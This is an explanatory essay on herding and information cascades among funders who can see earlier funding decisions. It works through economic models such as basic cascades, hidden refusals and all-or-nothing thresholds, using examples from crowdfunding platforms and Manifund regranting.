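# Herding and information cascades when research funding decisions are public

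## How public funding platforms work and what counts as copying

Herding, in the funding of research and other projects, means that funders make the same decisions as earlier funders because they saw those decisions. It can arise wherever funding decisions are public. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter display a running total while a campaign is open, and some also display who gave and how much. Regranting platforms, where donors give budgets to chosen people called regrantors to grant at their own discretion, publish even more, because regrantors usually explain each grant in public. Economists have had a theory of such situations since 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on it. The worry is that a funder who sees ten earlier gifts may take them for ten favourable judgements, when only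 the first one or two givers looked into the project.

In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues sought funding for a six-month AI safety project on Manifund, a website for open fundraising and regranting. They wanted to test "developmental interpretability", an attempt to understand neural networks through the abrupt changes they undergo in training. In their proposal, they said they had secured no other funding. Evan Hubinger, a well-known alignment researcher with a regranting budget, funded the project and endorsed it. Two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, then added money from their own budgets. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* attributes their contributions to "his funding and endorsement".

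Kidd may have been copying Hubinger when he gave $20,000, but he may well have known Hoogland's work himself. Richardson points out in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Kidd is a co-founder of MATS. Outsiders can't tell how much of his decision came from Hubinger's gift and how much from what he already knew.

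The public comments partly explain funders' decisions. When Hubinger funded a different project on Manifund, he listed its strengths, his reservations, how he had chosen the amount and any conflicts of interest. He wrote that he would have covered the full request if his budget hadn't been running low, and he invited others to add to his grant. He also mentioned that someone he trusted had recommended it. A small grant therefore doesn't necessarily mean the funder had little enthusiasm for the project, and the first funder listed may already be following someone who doesn't appear on the page.

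### What a visitor can see

The evidence on copying comes from several kinds of platform, which differ in what funders get in return. On reward platforms such as Kickstarter, backers pledge money towards a product and receive it if the project succeeds. Lending platforms divide a loan among many small lenders, who expect interest, and equity platforms sell stakes in young companies. Donors on platforms such as GoFundMe are promised nothing in return. Scientific crowdfunding raises money from the public for research projects, and regranting lets someone who is expected to know the field decide where a donor's money goes.

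The public history, meaning the earlier funding decisions that a later funder can see, also varies widely between these sites. *How does Observational Learning Impact Crowdfunding Outcomes* (Aslan, Bakir and Cavdar, 2024) describes how Kickstarter shows the money raised so far and the number of backers, and lets backers comment. Kickstarter never publishes the size of an individual pledge, according to its page *If I make a pledge, what information does the project creator receive?*. However, visitors can click on a commenter's name to see the other projects that person has backed, as Kickstarter's *What's my profile page and what appears on it?* explains. Crowdfunder, a British site, shows the whole timeline of contributions with amounts and usernames, though backers can hide their usernames, as its page *Can I pledge anonymously?* explains.

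On donation sites, donors and organisers control much of what visitors see. GoFundMe shows a progress meter, and donors can keep their names off the page, according to its help article *Donating as "Anonymous" on the fundraiser page*. GiveSendGo lets organisers hide givers' names, the amounts, the comments or even the total, according to its *How to Make All Givers Anonymous*. This makes the records harder to study, because an organiser with a disappointing total has a reason to hide it. In the United States, a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw requires equity platforms to offer channels where people can discuss an offering with each other and with the company.

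Manifund is the most open of these platforms. When it launched regranting, it promised to publish the regrantor's identity, the recipient, the project description, the size of the grant and the written reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 such grants to 201 projects, an average of fewer than two per project. The group of funders is tiny, and its members are known by name and reputation. A regrantor therefore sees that a particular expert has funded a project, rather than that 900 strangers have pledged, as a Kickstarter visitor might. Findings about how large totals attract backers may apply poorly to regranting, where the usual question is whether a second or third person follows the first.

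Platforms also differ in what they do when a campaign falls short. Under an all-or-nothing threshold, which Kickstarter uses, the platform collects pledges only if the total reaches a set goal. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* explains that the creator sets the goal and a deadline of one to sixty days, and that backers may cancel before the campaign ends. American equity crowdfunding has a similar rule. Under the text reprinted in Deloitte's *Requirements for Issuers*, a company must state that it will sell no securities if commitments miss the target by the deadline.

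Under a keep-it-all rule, the project keeps whatever people pledge, whether or not it reaches the goal. GoFundMe follows this rule and sets no closing date (GoFundMe, *Answers to Common Fundraising Questions*). Some sites, including Crowdfunder and Startnext, offer both rules (Crowdfunder, *What happens if I don't reach my project target?*; Startnext, *What happens if the financing target is not reached?*, 2026). Older research often uses Indiegogo as its keep-it-all example, but Indiegogo ended the option for new campaigns in autumn 2025. One reason it gave was that a project that misses its goal may fail to deliver.

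The funding rule affects what people can infer from an early gift. Kickstarter backers pay only if enough others also pledge, and they can withdraw their pledges in the meantime. A donor to a keep-it-all campaign pays regardless of how much others give. Other things equal, the keep-it-all gift is stronger evidence that the donor believes in the project.

### Private signals, herds and cascades

A private signal is what a funder knows or believes about a project from their own investigation, before looking at what others did. Hubinger's experience of mentoring Hoogland was a private signal, and so was whatever Kidd knew through MATS. Later funders ordinarily see the decision and have to guess the signal behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a hypothetical case in which everyone also sees all earlier signals. Evidence then keeps accumulating, and people who arrive late are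 almost certain to choose correctly. When only actions are visible, the evidence can stop growing after a few decisions. Written reasons of the kind Manifund publishes fall between these two cases because they reveal part of the private signal.

An information cascade occurs when a funder's best choice is the same whether their private signal is good or bad, so later funders learn nothing from that choice. It is called an approval cascade if everyone funds and a rejection cascade if everyone declines. Rejection cascades are hard to spot on a real platform because the page shows who gave but not who looked and left.

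"Herding" is the broader term. It covers any case in which funders follow others because they saw them act, even if each funder still weighs their own evidence. Economists use the word inconsistently. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it has several meanings, and they call it a herd whenever everyone ends up permanently acting alike, even if the reason is overwhelming evidence.

A run of identical choices does not establish a cascade. In February 2026 five regrantors on Manifund gave to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda wrote that he had asked the group to apply. Ethan Perez wrote that its work had opened up new areas in his own safety research. Neither could have got those reasons from the other's gift, which is some sign that both were using private signals. Two of the others are listed with an amount and no explanation, so one can say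 very little about them. To show that a funder was in a cascade, one would have to know that they would have given even if their own investigation had gone badly. A cascade can also exist without a long run of identical choices, because the next funder may be much better informed and ignore the earlier gifts.

### Other reasons why gifts cluster

On every platform, some projects receive many gifts and others receive few. Donors may be learning from earlier donors, but there are many other possible explanations, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern of giving.

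Funders can agree without copying one another because they read the same proposal and reach the same view of its quality. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each funder, without seeing the others' decisions, backs 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. Each funder then backs half of all proposals. If four funders' decisions were unrelated, all four would back the same proposal about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Instead, they would do so about 21% of the time, because they would all back 41% of the good proposals and almost none of the weak ones. If shared evidence explains all the agreement, hiding earlier gifts should change nothing, and a gift that an experimenter makes to a randomly chosen project should not lead others to give.

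Other people's money can also make a further gift more useful. A pledge to an all-or-nothing campaign achieves something only if the campaign reaches its goal, so backers have reason to care how close the total is. One funder on Manifund explained that a $1,500 contribution was enough to bring a project to "its min bar", and deliberately left a small gap for others. If backers give mainly for this reason, giving should speed up as the total nears the goal and slow down once the campaign has passed it, and it should matter little who gave the earlier money. This motive can also lead to crowding out, in which people give less to a project because others have already given.

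Attention can also bring more gifts to projects that already have money. A site that ranks projects by popularity sends more visitors to those projects; Indiegogo (2025), for instance, advertised daily rankings of the most followed and most funded projects. Each visitor may still judge as carefully as before. If so, the number of visitors should rise after a burst of gifts while the share who give stays flat, and people who arrive through a direct link should not respond to the ranking. Checking this requires page-view data, which a public list of gifts does not include.

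A founder's announcement also tends to bring in friends, colleagues and past customers together, and their gifts would follow one another just as closely if the site hid every total. These gifts would probably follow soon after the founder's messages and come disproportionately from accounts that have backed no other campaign. Backers can also recruit others, and Kickstarter says the funding goal gives early backers a reason to do so. In that case one gift does cause the next, but through a personal request rather than anything on the page.

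Funders may also follow others to protect their reputations, even when they doubt the project. This is called reputational herding, and it happens because a mistake looks worse when no one else made it. Public grants make it possible. Manifund wants grants to be public partly so that regrantors build track records, which rewards careful work but also exposes anyone who is alone in backing an odd project that fails. If reputation drives the clustering, named funders whose careers depend on their judgement should follow others more than donors who can hide their names.

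Some people may like doing what others do. They would copy earlier givers even when those givers clearly know nothing about the project, and the number of givers would influence them more than the givers' expertise. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect pressure to conform to keep behaviour steady, whereas a small piece of public information can overturn a cascade because the people in it are close to indifferent between their options. If gifts stop as soon as a mildly discouraging fact about a project becomes public, conformity is a poor explanation for the earlier gifts.

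When funders copy others out of concern for their reputation or a wish to conform, they still have their own opinions, but their gifts do not reveal them. The next person who reads the page learns about as little from such a gift as from one made in a cascade. Most real cases mix several of these explanations, as Bikhchandani and colleagues say of applications generally.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

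The easiest of the three questions to study is whether later funders respond to the public history at all, since an experimenter can vary what people see and watch what they do. Funders could respond to earlier decisions by copying them or by doing nearly the opposite. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes the problem of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay.

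A funder's response to someone else's endorsement does not show that the funder has stopped using their own information. Kidd could have weighed Hubinger's endorsement heavily and still have declined if he had found a serious flaw in the proposal. The difference matters when someone counts a project's backers. Richardson, writing for Manifund, says he would have been happier about one large grant if it had come from several regrantors, "as with Timaeus" (the organisation that Hoogland's team became), because that would be further evidence from several experts. But according to Manifund, two of the four regrantors who backed that project gave because Hubinger had. Their grants are further evidence only to the extent that they would have declined if their own view of the project had been unfavourable.

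Even funders who defer completely to someone else may do well if that person knows more than they do. In a theoretical model by Aslan and colleagues, where two projects compete for backers, seeing earlier decisions always benefits the backers, especially when the early ones are experts. The amount of money raised can't show whether copying makes results worse, because copying would inflate that amount. Aslan and colleagues describe two smartwatch campaigns, Pebble and Kreyos, which launched about a year apart with similar goals and prices. Pebble raised over $10 million, and its watch exceeded expectations. Kreyos raised over $1.5 million, but its watch arrived very late, with defects and without many of the promised features.

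Buyers of a watch soon find out whether it is any good, but research is harder to judge. The grants to Hoogland's team paid for finding out whether a research programme was viable, so a well-founded "no" would also have been a success. A funder who looked only at whether the idea worked would have counted that answer as a failure.

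## Why sensible funders can copy a mistake: the basic cascade model

A funder can copy others without being lazy or timid. In 1992 economists published two models in which everyone reasons correctly and wants to choose well, yet nearly everyone can end up making the same bad choice. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses the example of two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B, side by side. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each of 100 diners also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. If the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first, she goes to A. The second diner's tip for B cancels out the tip he infers from her choice, so he falls back on the 51% and follows her. He would have gone to A whatever his tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from him and faces the same problem. All 100 eat at A, although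 their pooled tips would have made it practically certain that B was better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch built the other model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). It is closer to a funding page because each person accepts or rejects a single option. The simplified version in the later review by Bikhchandani and colleagues is easy to apply to grants.

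### How the third funder comes to ignore their own evidence

Funders consider the same proposal one after another. The proposal is equally likely to be good or weak. Each funder investigates and gets a private signal, which is right with probability p, where p is above one half. The signals are independent in that one funder's error makes no other funder's error more likely. Each funder then gives or declines, knowing all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. A grant is worth making if the chance that the project is good exceeds 50%, and a funder who puts it at exactly 50% follows their own signal. Everyone knows these rules.

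Suppose p is 0.6, so an investigation is only somewhat better than a coin toss. A good signal multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a bad signal divides them by 1.5. One good signal and one bad signal cancel, so only the difference between the numbers of good and bad signals matters.

The first funder has only their own signal and follows it. If they give, everyone can infer that the signal was good. The second funder then gives if their own signal is also good, but if it is bad, their estimate returns to 50% and they decline under the rule for ties. Either way, the second decision also reveals that funder's signal.

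If the first two funders have both given, the third knows of two good signals before looking at their own. A bad signal would cancel one of them and leave the other, so the chance that the project is good would still be 60%. The third funder therefore gives regardless of what their own investigation found, which is called an information cascade.

| Funder | Gifts so far | Own signal | Chance the project is good | Decision |
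|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | good | 60% | gives |
| Second | 1 | good | 69% | gives |
| Second | 1 | bad | 50% | declines |
| Third | 2 | good | 77% | gives |
| Third | 2 | bad | 60% | gives |
| Fourth | 3 | bad | 60% | gives |

The fourth funder sees three gifts but knows that the third would have been made regardless of that funder's own assessment. The fourth funder and everyone later are therefore in the same position as the third. The public history implies a 69% chance that the project is good, whether the page lists two gifts or two hundred. If the first two funders decline, the same reasoning produces a rejection cascade. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third funder is in the same position as the first.

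### How often everyone is wrong

Suppose the project is good. The first two funders both get good signals with probability p², and everyone after them gives. They both get bad signals with probability (1 − p)², and everyone after them turns down a good project. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two funders start afresh with the same odds. Sooner or later some pair agrees, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is

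(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The same formula applies to a weak project, except that the mistake is an approval cascade. It gives 0.16/0.52, or about 31%, at p = 0.6 and 0.09/0.58, or about 16%, at p = 0.7. In the 1992 version, an undecided funder tosses a coin. This raises the figures to about 37% and 25%, because the second gift may reflect only the toss.

Cascades also start early. At p = 0.6, fewer than four funders on average act on their own evidence before a cascade begins, and the chance that no cascade has begun after 20 funders is below 0.1%.

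Copying still helps each funder who does it, since a funder working alone would be wrong 40% of the time at p = 0.6 and 30% of the time at p = 0.7. But the group does worse than it would by combining independent judgments. If 21 funders investigate, decide without seeing one another's choices and go with the majority, their chance of error, by the binomial distribution, is about 17% when p is 0.6 and about 3% when p is 0.7. With 101 funders and p at 0.6, the majority errs only about 2% of the time, while the cascade is still wrong 31% of the time. At both levels of accuracy, a cascade of any length is about as reliable as a majority vote among five independent funders.

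The outcome also depends on who goes first. If the signals arrive in the order good, good, bad, bad, everyone gives, but if the same four arrive as bad, bad, good, good, nobody does. In the extreme case, 19 of 21 funders have bad signals and all 21 give, because the two with good signals went first. A founder would therefore benefit from approaching the most sympathetic funders first. Later funders who suspected this would have to discount the early gifts. In the model they have no reason to, because the order is random.

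### Why a long herd can end suddenly

A cascade rests on very little evidence, however many people have joined it. Suppose that, after a long run of gifts at p = 0.6, a critic publishes an unfavourable finding that is exactly as informative as one funder's investigation. The chance that the project is good falls from 69% to 60%. A funder whose own signal is bad now puts that chance at 50% and declines. This ends the cascade, although gifts may well continue if the next few signals are good. In the 1992 version of the model, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even slightly weaker news can end a cascade, since one of the two gifts that started it may have come from a coin toss.

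They also calculated how much occasional news of this kind helps. With p at 0.75 and no public news, the herd is on the right choice 81% of the time when the 1,000th person decides. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Public information released before anyone has decided can make funders' decisions less accurate. Suppose a website publishes an assessment of a proposal that is slightly more accurate than a funder's private signal. The first funder follows it even against their own evidence, and so does everyone else. The whole group then relies on one signal and is right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 69% without the assessment. A highly accurate assessment, however, would leave everyone better off.

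The mere possibility that circumstances have changed can also break a cascade. In another example from the 1992 paper, the option's quality has a 10% chance of being redrawn after 100 people have chosen, and so a 5% chance of actually changing. The next person knows this and goes back to using their own signal. The herd then reverses with a probability of a little over 9%, nearly twice the probability that the quality has changed.

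The real cases in the paper are less persuasive than the mathematics. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The villagers had decided it tasted worse. That much first-hand experience could have ended the fashion whether or not the growers had been in a cascade.

### Which assumptions the result depends on

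Cascades form because a yes-or-no decision hides most of what a funder knows. Written reasons help. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people seldom pass on all their reasons, especially those they got from others, and that wrong cascades can then still form and last.

If funders could choose how much to give, their gifts would reveal more than a yes or no. Suppose each funder has $1,000 and gives a share equal to the chance that the project is good. At p = 0.6, the first funder gives $600 after a good signal and $400 after a bad one. If the first gave $600, the second gives $692 after a good signal and $500 after a bad one. Each amount reveals the funder's signal, so evidence keeps accumulating and late funders are almost certain to judge the project correctly.

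Bikhchandani and colleagues show that limiting the size of gifts can bring cascades back. If nobody may give more than $750, everyone gives exactly $750 once good signals lead by four, because even after a bad signal the chance that the project is good is still 77%. A weak project would reach that lead about 20% of the time. Real gifts have similar limits, since nobody can give less than zero and few people give more than a project has asked for. Offering more options can even make things worse. For instance, if funders can make an attractive small starter grant, they may all choose it before their own signals have had much effect.

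The strength of the best possible evidence also matters. Suppose a funder starts from even odds, and even the most convincing investigation could leave them no more than 75% sure that a project is good or that it is weak. Once the earlier decisions alone make either conclusion more than 75% likely, the next funder will follow them whatever the investigation finds. If there is no such limit, somebody will eventually have evidence strong enough to overrule any number of predecessors, such as proof that the main result is fabricated. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that in an endless line of people choosing between two options, the herd is certain to end up on the right one only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong.

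This is not much comfort to funders, because the wait for the decisive person can be extremely long, and nobody can tell from data whether overwhelming signals are very rare or don't exist. The result also assumes an endless line of people, while each Manifund project gets only a few grants.

Smith and Sørensen also considered people with different preferences, and found that learning can stall without a herd. Later funders may be unable to tell whether a gift reflects good news about the project or a donor with unusual aims. In that case, new decisions stop adding information while everyone is still unsure about the project, and people of each type keep splitting between giving and declining. Funders who disagree about which research is worth doing could end up in this position.

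Two more of the model's assumptions matter for real platforms. There is no price that changes with each decision, as there is in a prediction market, and funders don't gain or lose depending on how many others give, as they do when there is a funding threshold.

### When it costs something to investigate

Everyone in the basic model already has a signal, but people in a cascade don't use it. Real funders have to get their signal by reading the proposal and talking to people who know the applicants, and they can choose not to. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that copying starts sooner when people have this choice.

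Suppose an investigation costs a small amount, and p is again 0.6. Without investigating, the first funder can only guess, so an investigation raises their chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%. The second funder can be right 60% of the time just by copying the first. If the first gave, a good signal would not change the second funder's decision, and a bad signal would bring the chance that the project is good down to 50%, where giving and declining are equally good. Investigating gains the second funder nothing, so they skip it even if it costs very little. Everyone after them does the same. The whole group is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 31% when signals are free.

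The followers are no less accurate than if each had investigated alone, and they save the cost of investigating. They can be less accurate if they learn of the first decision unreliably. Suppose funders hear by word of mouth what an expert decided, and what they hear is right 95% of the time. Copying then makes them right 59% of the time. Investigating would raise that by only one percentage point, so most would still copy, and they would decide slightly less accurately than if they had never heard about the expert.

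Richer models lead to much the same conclusion. If every investigation takes at least some minimum amount of time or money, people eventually stop investigating, even if signals could be arbitrarily strong. Wrong cascades can also happen when asking earlier funders for their reasons takes a little effort, because at some point asking is no longer worth it and people copy the last funder instead. Manifund's published explanations make it very easy to find those reasons, but a funder still has to read them and judge whether they are sound.

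This version is more relevant to regranting than the basic one. A basic cascade can begin only with the third funder, and most projects on Manifund never have three. When investigating takes a lot of effort, the second funder already copies. In the basic model, bad news lets funders act on doubts they already have. But if only the first funder has investigated, later funders have no doubts to act on, and bad news helps only by giving someone a reason to investigate.

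### When nobody can see the refusals

The funders in the basic model see every refusal. The opening example in the 1992 paper is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper and therefore leans towards rejecting it too. Because an acceptance would end the process, only a rejection cascade can form. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant are in a similar position, because they are offered an organ only after everyone ahead of them has refused it. Zhang (2010), as summarised by Bikhchandani and colleagues, found strong evidence in American records that patients take earlier refusals as a sign of a poor kidney. As a result, usable kidneys go to waste despite a severe shortage.

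Funding pages, by contrast, list only the gifts. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) modelled this case in *Aggregate information cascades*. In their model, each person knows how many others have already given, but not how many declined or where they stand in the line. Only approval cascades can form. If everyone who saw an empty page declined regardless of their own evidence, nobody would ever give, and every page would be empty. An empty page would then reveal nothing about the project, so a funder with a good signal should give.

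When refusals are hidden, it takes more investments to start a cascade, because some people may have declined unseen. *Social learning with partial and aggregate information* (Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, 2024) gives the thresholds for signals that are right 70% of the time. A person with a bad signal should still invest after seeing four investments in a group of ten, or seven in a group of 19. In the basic model, two are enough if nobody has declined. Hiding refusals also favours weak projects. Half the projects in the model are bad, but people in these two groups invest nearly 60% of the time. In a very large group, an approval cascade is almost certain, whether the project is good or bad.

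That result holds only if funders don't know how long a project has been waiting, and visitors to a real site can often find out. As Cavatorta and colleagues explain, Herrera and Hörner (2013) studied people who know when they arrive and when each earlier investment was made. Someone who arrives late and sees few investments can infer that others probably looked and declined. Rejection cascades then become possible again, although people still invest more often than they refuse. A proposal that has gone three months without a gift could suffer this way even if hardly anyone has read it, because visitors can't tell whether others declined to give or never saw it. In laboratory experiments, people seem to treat an absence of investments as bad news even when the theory gives them no reason to.

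### When an expert goes first

A slightly more accurate first funder can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first funder is right 61% of the time and everyone else 60%. If the first backs a project, a second funder with a bad signal has slightly stronger evidence for it than against it, so they follow the first. So does everyone after them, and the group is wrong 39% of the time. If the first funder had been no better than the rest, the group would have been wrong only 31% of the time, because the outcome would have drawn on at least two funders' evidence.

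The group does gain from following an expert who is much more accurate than its other members. At p = 0.6, the expert must be right more than 69% of the time, and at p = 0.7, more than about 84%. Whether it was good that Weinberg and Kidd added money after Hubinger's grant to Hoogland's team depends partly on how much more Hubinger knew about the project than they did.

An expert does less damage by deciding second, because the first person's decision then still reveals a signal. An expert who decides late can also break a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts still use similar orders. The 1992 paper gives a reason why experts seldom go later unless a rule requires it. When people lose something by waiting, the best-informed person tends to act first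 because they gain least from watching others.

People who overrate their own judgement can have the opposite effect from a trusted leader. If the first ten funders all wrongly believe that their own evidence is much better than anyone else's, each follows their own signal. Their decisions then reveal ten signals to later funders, who benefit. In Banerjee's model, a large population also does better if the first several people cannot see one another's choices and everyone after them can see them all. The early group cannot learn from others, but its choices provide independent evidence.

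### When followers count copies as evidence

In the basic model, the third funder has good reasons for its bad decision, and the fourth knows that this decision adds no information about the project. Real people may not be so careful. When p = 0.6 and the first ten funders all give, the chance that the project is good is 69%. Someone who treats the ten gifts as independent favourable judgements multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gets 98%.

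Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled people who make this mistake, in work described in a review by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Each person assumes that everyone before them acted only on their own signal. The error persists even when people can choose any amount, which in the standard theory would let everyone learn the truth. Suppose the amount each funder gives reveals exactly how much evidence they think there is. The second funder correctly adds their own signal to the first funder's. The third adds both earlier amounts to their own signal, not realising that the second amount already includes the first signal, and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times. The tenth gives it 256 times as much weight as their own. If the first signal was wrong, later funders become highly confident in the wrong answer.

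This changes the likely effect of bad news. In the basic model, everyone knows that the herd rests on thin evidence, so one unfavourable finding can end it. Someone who has become overconfident, at 98%, would need about ten such findings to return to even odds. Bohren (2016), in another model covered by the review, found that people who badly underestimate how much others copy can become permanently attached to either the right or the wrong answer. Those who badly overestimate copying never settle, because they give too little weight to a long run of agreement and too much to a few dissenters. A herd that breaks up easily is therefore evidence that its members know how little information it rests on, while a persistent one could be a sign that they underestimate copying.

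### When copying protects a reputation

All the funders so far have wanted only to be right. Regrantors spend donors' money and may also want the donors to think well of them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) studied managers in that position. As Banerjee describes their model, some managers receive useful signals and others receive worthless ones, and managers can't tell which kind they have. Managers gain by persuading their employers that they were right. Well-informed people tend to agree with one another more often than badly informed people, so an employer who sees two managers make the same choice may think better of both. This gives the second manager a reason to hide a signal that conflicts with the first manager's choice.

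Herding driven by reputation can occur with only two people. In Banerjee's model, by contrast, a group of two does as well as it can, because there is nobody later to mislead. Reputation could therefore influence the second regrantor on a project even when there is no prospect of a longer cascade.

Reputation can also reward independence, since donors may particularly admire the first person to back a successful project. Banerjee considered such rewards and compared them to academic life, where most of the credit goes to whoever is first. Larger prizes for being first make people resist a crowd for longer, but a big enough crowd still convinces them that they won't win the prize.

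Letting junior people decide first works well in the basic model because it keeps the early decisions informative. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) found that this order can perform poorly when the people deciding care about how able they look.

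## What changes when a project needs several funders: thresholds, free riding and waiting

In the basic model, a funder who gives to a good project gains the same amount whether or not others follow. Real projects are often different. It may take three grants to cover a year's salary, so one grant alone achieves little. People who gave nothing can still use the findings. A funder who can wait until next month may prefer to see what others do first.

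### How a threshold protects early pledges

Cong and Xiao's *Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation* (2023) adds an all-or-nothing threshold to the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues. Funders still decide one after another, but those who pledge pay only if the number of pledges reaches the threshold. Those who decline neither gain nor lose. The simplest example has three funders and a threshold of two.

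Suppose signals are right 70% of the time. A pledge costs $60 and brings the funder a benefit worth $100 if the project is good and nothing if it is weak. Pledging is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the project is good exceeds 60%. Without a threshold, a refusal by the first funder ends the campaign. If the first funder has a bad signal and declines, a good signal brings the second funder's estimate back only to 50%, so the second funder declines whatever their signal, and so does the third.

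With a threshold of two, a second funder with a good signal can safely pledge, because they pay only if the third funder also pledges, and the third will pledge only with a good signal. Two good signals and one bad would make the chance 70%, so both would be right to pay. Cong and Xiao call the funder whose pledge would complete the total the "gatekeeper". Earlier funders can leave the final judgement to the gatekeeper, who has seen more decisions than they have.

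A funder with a bad signal should still decline. Suppose the first funder has declined and the second also has a bad signal. If the second pledged anyway, a third funder with a good signal would think there were two good signals and one bad, and would complete the funding. In fact there would be two bad signals and one good, and the second funder would have paid $60 for something worth $30 on average. Because funders with bad signals decline, each decision continues to reveal a signal.

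In this example, the threshold raises the chance of getting at least two pledges from 64% to 78% for a good project and from 15% to 22% for a weak one. A majority vote based on the three signals would give the same result.

Rejection cascades become possible again once the total is one pledge short of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is still two, and the first three of four funders decline, pledge and decline. The fourth can infer two bad signals and one good. Even a good signal of their own would raise the chance that the project is good to only 50%, and their pledge would meet the threshold, leaving no later funder able to stop the project. They therefore decline whatever their signal. Approval cascades can still start after two pledges, as in the basic model. Åstebro and co-authors have found evidence of rejection cascades in platform records.

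### Whether large crowds get it right

In the basic model, a cascade is no more accurate in a large crowd than in a small one. Cong and Xiao show that a threshold can change this if the project's owner also sets the price. One of their examples has 40 funders whose signals are right 70% of the time, a threshold of 22 pledges, and a price of about $97 for something worth $100 if the project is good. At that price, funders ignore bad signals only once good signals outnumber bad ones by five. A weak project is funded at most about 1.5% of the time, and a good one fails about as rarely. With equally accurate signals, the basic cascade is wrong 16% of the time.

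The high price delays approval cascades, and the threshold prevents rejection cascades until it is too late for them to matter. As the crowd grows, the owner's best price approaches the full value of a good project, mistakes disappear, and the owner ends up with almost all the gains.

A researcher can rarely set such a price. *The Crowdfunding Game* (Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky, 2017) is more relevant to grants in this respect, because it fixes the price at half of what a good project is worth. Everyone pledges at the same time, so nobody can copy. Even so, whatever the threshold, the probability of a correct outcome in a very large crowd cannot exceed (3p − 1)/(2p), where p is the accuracy of each signal. At p = 0.75, this limit is about 83%.

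The threshold causes the problem by encouraging people with bad signals to pledge. If only good projects could reach it, these people would pledge too, because they would pay only for good projects. But their pledges help weak projects reach the threshold. At p = 0.75, someone with a bad signal thinks the project is three times as likely to be weak as good, so pledging stops being attractive to them once a third of weak projects get funded. With a threshold of half the crowd, accuracy falls from about 90% with ten funders to 85% with 100 and 84% with 1,000.

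### What an early pledge reveals

People also differ in how much they know. *Mutual Insurance and Delegation in Sequential Fundraising* (Ban and Koren, 2021) models people who know how accurate their own signal is but not how accurate other people's are. The simplest case is a son whose plan needs the approval of both parents. Suppose Dad decides first, thinks the plan has a 40% chance of being good, and would benefit from a good plan as much as a bad one would hurt him. If the decision were his alone, he would say no. But if Mom approves 70% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, then out of 100 such plans she will approve 28 good ones and 18 bad ones, so Dad should say yes.

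Ban and Koren call this "mutual insurance". In its strongest form, which they call "delegation", early funders pledge regardless of their evidence. In one example, a project needs pledges from four of six funders, signals are between 65% and 80% accurate, and the project starts with a two-thirds chance of being good. The first two funders pledge whatever their signals. The third declines only if they have a bad signal that is more than two-thirds accurate. If the third pledges, the fourth does too, whatever their signal. The page then shows four pledges, although only the third depended on the funder's own evidence.

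In the basic model, the first decisions are informative and the later ones may be copies. Delegation can reverse this, but it depends on trust in the later funders. In Ban and Koren's model, nobody delegates when signal accuracy is spread evenly and some later funders may know nothing.

Thresholds also make rejection cascades much less likely in this model. If the best-informed funders are right 80% of the time and one more pledge is needed, everyone gives up once the chance that the project is good, given the public history, is 20% or less. If three more pledges are needed, they give up only when that chance is about 1.5% or less. An approval cascade starts at 80% in both cases.

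Cong and Xiao also find outcomes in which some funders pledge whatever their signals. For example, if everyone must pledge and the price is half the value of a good project, all but the last funder may pledge automatically and leave the decision to the last. Cong and Xiao mostly set such outcomes aside because funders do at least as well when their pledges reveal their signals. But real funders may not coordinate on the better outcome, and Ban and Koren advise against assuming that early pledges reflect people's judgement.

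### Which assumptions hold for research grants

Cong and Xiao's result depends on funders getting their money back if the total falls short. Kickstarter pledges work this way, but a grant that goes straight to the project does not. The protection also ends once the campaign succeeds, so funders lose their money if the research then fails.

The project must also have the same value for everyone. Cong and Xiao say this assumption fits loans and shares better than art or music, where personal taste matters most. Research is in between, because two funders may agree that an experiment will work but disagree about whether its result would matter. A gatekeeper whose priorities differ from those of earlier funders gives them much less protection.

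Funders in the model know their place in line and how many people are still to come. Visitors to a funding page have to guess both, although Cong and Xiao argue that the time since launch gives them a rough idea. A bigger problem for regranting is that there may be no later funder. Projects on Manifund get so few grants that a threshold of three could stop good ones just because too few regrantors looked at them.

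The main model also assumes that everyone gets a signal without any work. If investigating a proposal takes a week, the gatekeeper may be tempted to rely on the earlier pledges, while the earlier funders are relying on the gatekeeper. The proposal might then be funded without anyone having examined it carefully.

When funders can choose how much to pledge, a small pledge may be a way to keep a campaign open rather than a sign of doubt about the project. In one of Cong and Xiao's examples, a campaign has raised 9 of the 10.1 units it needs, but the evidence so far is poor. If a wealthy funder with a good signal pledges 1 unit, the next person can complete the total. But even a good signal wouldn't convince that person, so they decline and a rejection cascade begins. If the wealthy funder pledges only 0.3 units, three more people can make small pledges. If they also have good signals, the evidence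 becomes strong enough and the project is funded.

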